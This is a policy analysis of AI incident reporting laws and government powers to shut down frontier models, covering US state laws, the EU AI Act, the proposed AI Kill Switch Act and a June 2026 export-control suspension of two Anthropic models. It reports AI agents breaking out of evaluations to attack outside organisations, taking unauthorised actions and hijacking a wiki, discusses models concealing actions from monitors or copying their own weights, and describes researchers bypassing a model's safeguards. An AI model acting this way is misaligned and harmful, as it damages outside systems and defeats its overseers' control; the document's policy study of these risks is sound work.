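The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but were not built to recognise a novel incident like this one. Developers need to know which office to contact, and someone there needs to recognise why the report matters.

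### Whether any rule required earlier notice

If 12 August counts as the date of discovery, the foreign deadlines would have been:

- 15 August under a 72-hour rule like New York's or Illinois's;
- 17 August under the EU code's rule for serious cybersecurity breaches;
- 27 August under California's rule.

But probably none of these rules required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California's was, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training. This may not be the fourth kind of incident, which requires both deception of the developer and materially increased catastrophic risk, because a model can bypass a safeguard without deceiving its developer.

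The EU code fits better, because OpenAI has signed it and it specifically covers cybersecurity breaches. But it is debatable whether this breach was "serious" and whether the code covers an internal prototype. Any report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which would have had no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

Among the reporting duties in the state laws, only the 24-hour rule might lead a developer to contact a foreign government directly, since its text doesn't expressly limit the "appropriate" authority to American ones. The rule applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the breach of a statistics portal didn't pose.

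Australia's data breach law mainly puts the duty to report breaches on the organisation that holds the data, and Services Australia couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. So Australia seems to have depended on OpenAI's willingness to tell it about the breach.

### What Australia proposes

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for not "rapidly" notifying it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has accepted all 18 of a review's recommendations. One is to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety problems including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". In another, the review suggests making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful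 conduct.

The security requirements would apply throughout a model's development and deployment, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. If the reporting duty has the same scope, it would cover a prototype like the one in June. The government plans to legislate in 2027 and has not yet defined "rapidly" in hours or said when the reporting period would start.

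Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee wants the government to go further and place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. This proposal is the most likely to shorten the delay before anyone notices a breach, if the experts can see the logs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents. His support is some evidence that a deadline would be workable, although he was also there to apologise and could not easily object.

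### Incidents during testing

OpenAI was measuring its models' maximum hacking ability in the evaluation that led to July's attack on Hugging Face, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency. OpenAI had therefore asked the models to hack, but not to attack an outside company. Reporting rules have to distinguish the two, because otherwise developers would have to report every successful attack in a practice network, which is an ordinary test result.

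California's exclusion for tests applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a hacking benchmark is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. If agents deceived OpenAI's monitors during such a test, the exclusion probably wouldn't apply, but OpenAI would have to report the deception only if it also materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in itself is not on the list of reportable incidents, so a model can attack a real company during a test without triggering a report to California.

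The EU code's list of incidents has no similar exclusion, and a break-in at a company that hosts AI models for much of the industry could well count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The main uncertainty is whether the act's research exemption applies.

A developer may also be slow to notice an incident. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. If so, neither the Californian nor the EU reporting period would have started during the attack, when a warning would have been most useful.

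The state laws require the developer to report incidents, but sometimes someone else is testing the model. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during its own evaluations (Cai, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). An outside tester could report through the channel that all three states must provide for the public, but doesn't have to.

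### Confidentiality and other governments

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The exemption probably makes developers more candid, and it also withholds details, such as how a model escaped its controls, that could help someone repeat the incident. The public instead gets an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may struggle to publish anything informative without identifying the company involved.

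Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks that the agents were targeting the site.

No US state has to warn another government. California and Illinois may send reports to their own legislatures, governors and state agencies, and to the federal government, but neither state's list includes foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", taking into account the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. That wording seems broad enough to include Australia, but it doesn't give foreign governments a right to receive the reports.

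A Californian official who learned of a breach in Canberra would therefore probably have to tell the US federal government and hope that it told the Australian government. The delay could be serious if the same model was still running and attacking similar systems elsewhere. A simple rule would fix most of this problem by requiring the developer to notify its own regulator, the owner of any outside system its model had broken into, and the cyber security agency of the country where that system was located, all at the same time.

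### The danger of too many reports

Broad definitions of a reportable incident make serious reports harder to spot among minor ones. OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs to find incidents like the Medicare breach. If one run in a million involved something reportable, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Services Australia took a day and a half to find one email, so an agency that received hundreds of reports about agents ignoring minor instructions could easily miss a serious one about a hospital.

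Fines may also lead companies to report doubtful cases just to be safe. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. For now, the risk of over-reporting is small in the American states, where most kinds of incident count only if somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous. Australia faces a bigger risk if it interprets "misaligned behaviour" literally, since that could include an agent editing the wrong file.

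Australia could reduce the risk by requiring urgent reports only when a model has affected people or systems outside the developer's control, stolen or copied its own weights, or disabled its monitoring. Developers could report other incidents in a regular summary, as large developers already do in California for their assessments of in-house risk. Officials would still see patterns in the near misses without treating each one as an emergency.

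## Legal powers to order a model withdrawn

After a dangerous incident, a developer needs the technical means to stop its model, and a government needs the legal power to order it to do so if it won't act. A law can provide one without the other. An order also tends to affect more people than it targets when the developer lacks precise controls. In June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

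The EU has the clearest power to withdraw a frontier model. Members of the US Congress have proposed several versions, but none is law.

### The steps of a shutdown

A developer runs many copies of a model at once, often in several data centres, so no single switch turns it off. Stopping it can involve six different steps:

- Throttling slows the model down or limits how much each customer can use it. This buys time, but a slow attack can still succeed.
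- Suspending accounts removes particular users. It works well against one criminal group and not at all against a fault in every copy.
- Cutting off access stops all customers from sending new requests.
- Halting the running copies ends the work they have already started, including the developer's own internal work.
- Preserving evidence means keeping the model's weights and the logs of what it did, so that investigators can find the cause.
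- Restoring service means deciding that the problem is fixed and letting customers back in, perhaps in stages.

Cutting off a customer's access to a model does not necessarily stop copies that are already running. If a customer gives an AI agent a ten-hour task at 9 a.m. and the developer closes the customer's account at 10 a.m., the agent may carry on until the evening unless the developer also stops it. The agent may also have started programs on other companies' computers, and these will keep running after it stops. A thorough shutdown therefore includes cancelling the agent's passwords and warning the owners of any systems it has used.

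California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they respond to safety incidents, but don't require them to be able to do what they describe.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

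The Commission can request the second kind, measures to reduce a risk, only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The text doesn't attach this condition to withdrawal or recall, so the Commission could arguably order the most drastic measure without evaluating the model first. In practice it would probably want an evaluation or other strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a court could overturn one that wasn't.

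The AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. The act also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, including at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

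The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is the same as for refusing an evaluation, which for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover. The provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

The power covers only the EU market. A provider could block users in Paris and keep serving users in Zurich. That would protect people in the EU from a faulty chatbot, but not from a hacker in Zurich who uses the model to attack a French hospital.

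Article 93 covers models. If an AI system built on a model presents a risk, national authorities can order a business to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If one medical chatbot has a fault, for example, they can order its withdrawal without affecting the underlying model.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures let regulators warn a provider of a public AI service and order it to correct a breach by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. This would be a crude way to stop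 an AI model because it could also cut off hospitals and banks.

China's power to suspend a service is quick to use and flexible. A suspension order would cut off a chatbot's users in mainland China, but it would not remove the model's weights from a download site abroad.

In South Korea, Article 40 of the AI Basic Act lets the science minister investigate suspected breaches of certain duties, including the safety duties for high-performance systems. If the minister finds a breach, they can order the company to stop or correct it. Because the order requires a breach, it may not help if a developer has followed the rules and its model still turns out to be dangerous. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least the first year. A large developer would therefore have little financial reason to obey,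 although it might well do so to protect its reputation.

The United Kingdom has no law specifically for withdrawing a frontier model. Its broadest alternative is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of energy or money, so an AI-driven attack on the power grid could qualify. Ministers can act only if the regulations are urgently needed and existing laws may not be enough.

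These regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. These time limits are a good safeguard against abuse. But the maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, and Britain would struggle to enforce them against an American company with servers in Virginia. It would probably have to ask the developer to cooperate, or get British internet companies to block the service.

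### California's vetoed bill

The best-known attempt to require an off switch was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model.

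The bill focused on the developer's ability to shut a model down. It didn't let an official order a shutdown directly, though the Attorney General could have asked a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener's next bill became SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement.

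### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the idea in Congress on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines a duty to be able to stop a model with a government power to order that the model be stopped.

The bill covers a company that operates an AI system trained with more than $100 million of computing power, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. The state laws instead count all of a company's revenue. A social media company that earns $50 billion from advertising but only $300 million from its AI model would meet the states' revenue threshold but fall outside the federal bill.

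The $100 million depends on the market price of cloud computing, which makes it an unstable threshold. The earlier 400-billion-parameter model needed about 25,000 H100 chips for 90 days:

25,000 × 90 × 24 = 54 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour this costs $108 million, which is enough for the bill to cover the model, but at $1.80 it costs about $97 million, which is not. Rental prices tend to fall as chips age, so the threshold would rise over time when measured in FLOP. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct for this when updating the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

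Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

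### What would trigger a federal order

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
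- the developer loses control, which includes the model pursuing a goal that nobody intended, changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the second of the four kinds of incident requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware says the power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The other three are quite broad, so an agent that hides a trivial mistake from its monitor might qualify, but the order would have to be proportionate.

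The power is narrow in that DHS could use it only after a covered incident had occurred. If testers found that a model already on sale gave expert help with making a dangerous virus, but nobody had yet misused it, DHS might be unable to order anything, because the model may not have hidden anything or escaped anyone's control. The bill would have DHS consider graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, but only when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do.

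The exclusion for testing may be a bigger problem. Covered incidents exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to an article on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards. But Tom's Hardware points out that, because of the exclusion, an identical attack wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power.

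DHS could reply that the test ended when the models broke out. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still under way. The drafters could fix this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

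### Obeying or contesting the order

A company that receives an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and logs, tell users what it can about how the order affects them, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

If DHS issued an order at noon on 1 March 2027, the company would have 48 hours, until noon on 3 March, to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't answer by 8 March, the request would fail. The company would also have until 30 April to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Asking DHS to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order, so the model would normally stay off for at least the first week unless a court intervened or DHS lifted the order sooner.

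The bill has no provisions for restoring service. An order has no expiry date, and a company that fixes the fault has no right to return the model to service and no formal way to make DHS review the repair.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. Other violations, such as failing to build the shutdown tools, could cost up to $2 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns about $55 million a day, so it might lose more by switching off its main model than by paying the fine for defying an order. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which a company would find much harder to treat as a business expense.

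One exception could seriously weaken the duty. A failure caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a shutdown tool failed during an emergency, the company could say it had discovered the defect that day and avoid any fine by repairing it within 30 days. The bill would be stronger if it required regular shutdown drills, so that companies found such defects earlier.

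Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a similar bill in the Senate, but senators didn't expect any of their AI bills to advance, according to the September report *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The other federal proposals

The other main proposals would give the Commerce Department the leading role. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original cosponsors, has since released a revised version without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is a discussion draft. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft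 bill, which Politico published in October.

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills are not law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a new regulator in the US Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who decides | Main evidence | Role of the courts | Stronger state laws |
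|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | Review after the order | No general override |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce | Assessments by independent verifiers | Ordinary review of agency decisions, unless the bill changes it | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce, which must approve a model before release | Assessments by independent verifiers | Same | Stay in force |
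| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Sponsors promise "due process" | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Decides before any order | Overrides frontier AI laws |

The MONITOR Act requires a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas the other bills let it release one unless the government stops it. Requiring approval gives officials the most control over a model before anyone can copy it, but the regulator's delays and mistakes can also hold back safe models.

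The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside developers to test models before internal use and before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording seems to cover the virus example above, because it doesn't require an incident to happen first. According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months to do so.

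The revised FRONTIER Act lets the government block a model and leaves stronger state laws in force. Some summaries may describe the earlier July version, which differs on both points. According to MLex, the July version would have overridden state laws that imposed new duties on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the override would take effect at once while the federal system of verifiers would take years to build, and that developers would decide whether to release their own dangerous models.

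The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have set an unusual safety standard, requiring a developer to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed it, considering the probability and size of both. The principle is sensible, but a developer could justify a real chance of disaster by predicting enormous medical or economic benefits, which are about as hard to verify as the risks.

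### Anthropic's draft

To get a model blocked under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk on the scale shown in the table. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

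Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would have to decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it could leave fewer ways to stop one than exist today.

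The case for the draft is that a judge is more independent than an official. A government department had recently shut down two of Anthropic's models, so the company had good reason to want a court involved, as well as an obvious commercial interest. Going to court first need not be slow, since American judges can issue temporary orders within a day in ordinary civil cases. But this works only if the judge can act on incomplete evidence, and a requirement to prove an *imminent* catastrophe makes that difficult. The instruction to weigh only one side's harms is hard to defend.

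After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

Senate negotiators have considered another bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

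### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

None of these powers reaches the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer cannot disable those copies remotely and usually doesn't know who has them. Users can also copy, change or rename the model.

Suppose 10,000 people download a model before a government acts, and 99% of them obey an order to delete it. That leaves 100 copies, and any of their owners can share the model again. The people who ignore the order are likely to include those the government is most worried about.

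Published weights create a drafting problem for a shutdown duty, because a developer can't shut down copies that other people hold. SB 1047 dealt with this by covering only copies that the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit. If DHS read the bill literally, a company that sold a hosted model and also published its weights would have to be able to stop every copy, so it could comply only by not publishing them. When DHS updates the definitions, it would have to consider how companies make weights available, which gives it room to avoid that result. But a rule with such a large effect on open models would be better in the bill itself.

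A government can still make a downloaded model harder to get and use:

- It can order the developer and any download sites it has power over to remove the weights, which slows further copying.
- It can order cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a cloud company that earned at least $500 million from hosting a covered model could receive an order itself, even if another company had trained it.
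- It can forbid businesses and public bodies to use it.
- It can warn the likely targets and help them fix the weaknesses that the model exploits.

The third measure works better on a bank than on a criminal gang. The fourth takes longer but works against every copy, including those abroad. For example, if a model is good at finding one kind of software flaw, repairing such flaws in a hospital's software protects the hospital no matter who runs the model.

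Maldonado concludes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the most useful time to intervene is before publication. This is a strong argument for testing open-weight models more carefully than closed ones before release, because nobody can fully reverse a mistake. However, a US testing rule wouldn't bind a Chinese developer with no business in the United States.

### Speed and due process

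The case for letting an official act before a full hearing is that an AI agent can do a lot of damage during the legal process. If a model is attacking hospitals, ten working days is too long to wait for the developer's reply. The EU's exception for urgent cases and the AI Kill Switch Act both allow this.

An official could misuse an emergency power to punish a company for its politics, help a competitor or gain an advantage in a negotiation. The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection by requiring consultation with two other officials and a report to Congress, and by allowing the company to go to court. But DHS would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order and then judge the company's first appeal. The broad definition of loss of control increases the risk of misuse, because a hostile official could probably find some unintended behaviour in almost any widely used agent.

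Maldonado wants written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, set timelines and an appeal. She also wants the government to first tell the company about a flaw privately and give it time to repair it, as security researchers do with ordinary software. That seems right for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but it would be a poor response to an attack already in progress.

A short-lived order would address much of both concerns. An official could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. Britain's emergency regulations work similarly, with Parliament in place of the court. The government would have to put its evidence in writing within a week, and an unjustified shutdown would end without the company having to prove anything.

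### Dependence on AI services

An order that shuts down a model to protect one target from attack may stop hundreds of other organisations from working, because hospitals, banks and software companies increasingly build a particular model into their work. Maldonado expects careful buyers to keep backups and split work between suppliers, or to avoid the most capable American models for critical tasks. She argues that foreign buyers will see those models as a service that Washington can cut off, and that this helps Chinese developers of open-weight models.

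Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, makes the opposite argument: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." On this view, customers will trust AI with more important work if they know that someone can stop it. The argument is more convincing for the developer's ability to stop a model than for the government's power to order a stop. A hospital benefits if its supplier can halt a malfunctioning agent, but it may trust that supplier less if an official can switch the service off without warning.

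Backups would reduce the conflict, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have DHS consider them. But an earlier version of the same model may share the fault that led to the order, so a hospital would be safer with a different supplier's model or with staff who can still do the work by hand.

Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting a closed American model, that the dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models. Otherwise, she argues, the restriction doesn't improve security. This requirement goes too far if it treats an ability as all-or-nothing. In the July tests on a simulated corporate network, the strongest closed models succeeded much more often than the open-weight Kimi K3. Attackers would probably do worse if they had to switch to the weaker model, so officials should compare how reliably each model does the dangerous task.

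## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. The department used export controls because the United States had no law written for withdrawing AI models. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

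### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the order when that failed.

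The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and took effect immediately. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

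The order covered people living in the United States without citizenship or permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its other models stayed online.

The EU's normal notice period of at least ten working days would have given Anthropic until 26 June to respond, although the European Commission could have skipped it in an emergency.

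### How access came back

US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg reporting in Fortune (2026). Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions.

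| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved US institutions, with wider access under discussion |

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Since then, the limits on Mythos 5 seem to have depended on Anthropic's own choices and its discussions with the government.

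The government didn't publish its conditions for lifting the order. In the second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements or the list of approved organisations. He later wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

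The official quoted by Axios on 12 June had instead said that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic couldn't have met that condition by fixing its model.

Anthropic says its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and computing power for government testing.

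Blocking 99% of attempts offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that when an attempt gets through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

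### The "is informed" letter

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a transaction that didn't previously require one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters often come before a public rule on the same subject. A private letter makes sense here because BIS can stop a doubtful shipment to one factory without warning the buyer or waiting months for a regulation.

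The June letter was much broader, covering every foreign national in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model. Lutnick also required an "individually-validated license", which suits selling machines to a named factory. It's hard to see how Anthropic could have applied for one for each foreign user of a public chatbot.

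Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown (2026). One is § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

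Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the first ground applies to a defined set of countries, while the order covered people from many more, including Britain and Brazil. The government could reply that a Chinese spy might use a British person's account. That is possible, but the same argument could justify restricting almost any online service worldwide. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

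The second ground isn't limited to particular countries, but it seems to require more procedure. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer fits the first ground better than the second.

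### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in London uses Fable 5, they send text and get text back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. BIS has long held that a company doesn't export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, provided they can't download it and don't receive any code or controlled technology, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

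For a foreign national inside the United States, the government would have to show a "deemed export", a release of controlled technology or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt releases neither. It expects the government to point to the risk of distillation by foreign laboratories. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't count as a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't either.

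A narrower theory treats some of the model's answers as the controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export law covers information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for certain cyberattack tools. This theory could justify blocking particular answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

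The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules. The House's vote in January for the Remote Access Security Act supports them, because Congress wouldn't need to extend export law to remote access if the law already covered it. But the question hasn't been fully tested in court. An American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the order a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop.

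### Export controls on model weights

The weights themselves fit export law much better, since a company can hand over a copy of them. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control category for them, 4E091. According to JD Supra, it required a licence to export to any country the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover open-weight models.

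According to Morrison Foerster, BIS never enforced 4E091 and removed it in the November 2026 rule. Both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein write as if the AI Diffusion Rule had already been removed by June, but it was still in the regulations. Enforcing 4E091 wouldn't have caused the same shutdown. It would have restricted Anthropic's ability to send the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt or give a foreign employee a copy, but not its ability to use the models to answer a question from Frankfurt.

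Even without the category, BIS could send another developer a letter like Anthropic's, because Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the export regulations, including items without their own category. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. That order makes pre-release testing voluntary, but a developer that declines now has to consider the risk of a letter.

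A letter about weights would have a stronger legal basis than one about access, but it could harm the developer more. Rozenshtein points out that it could lock out the foreign researchers needed to fix the problem. It would also do little about an open-weight model, because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, according to Harvard Law Review.

The US Constitution may set another limit. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

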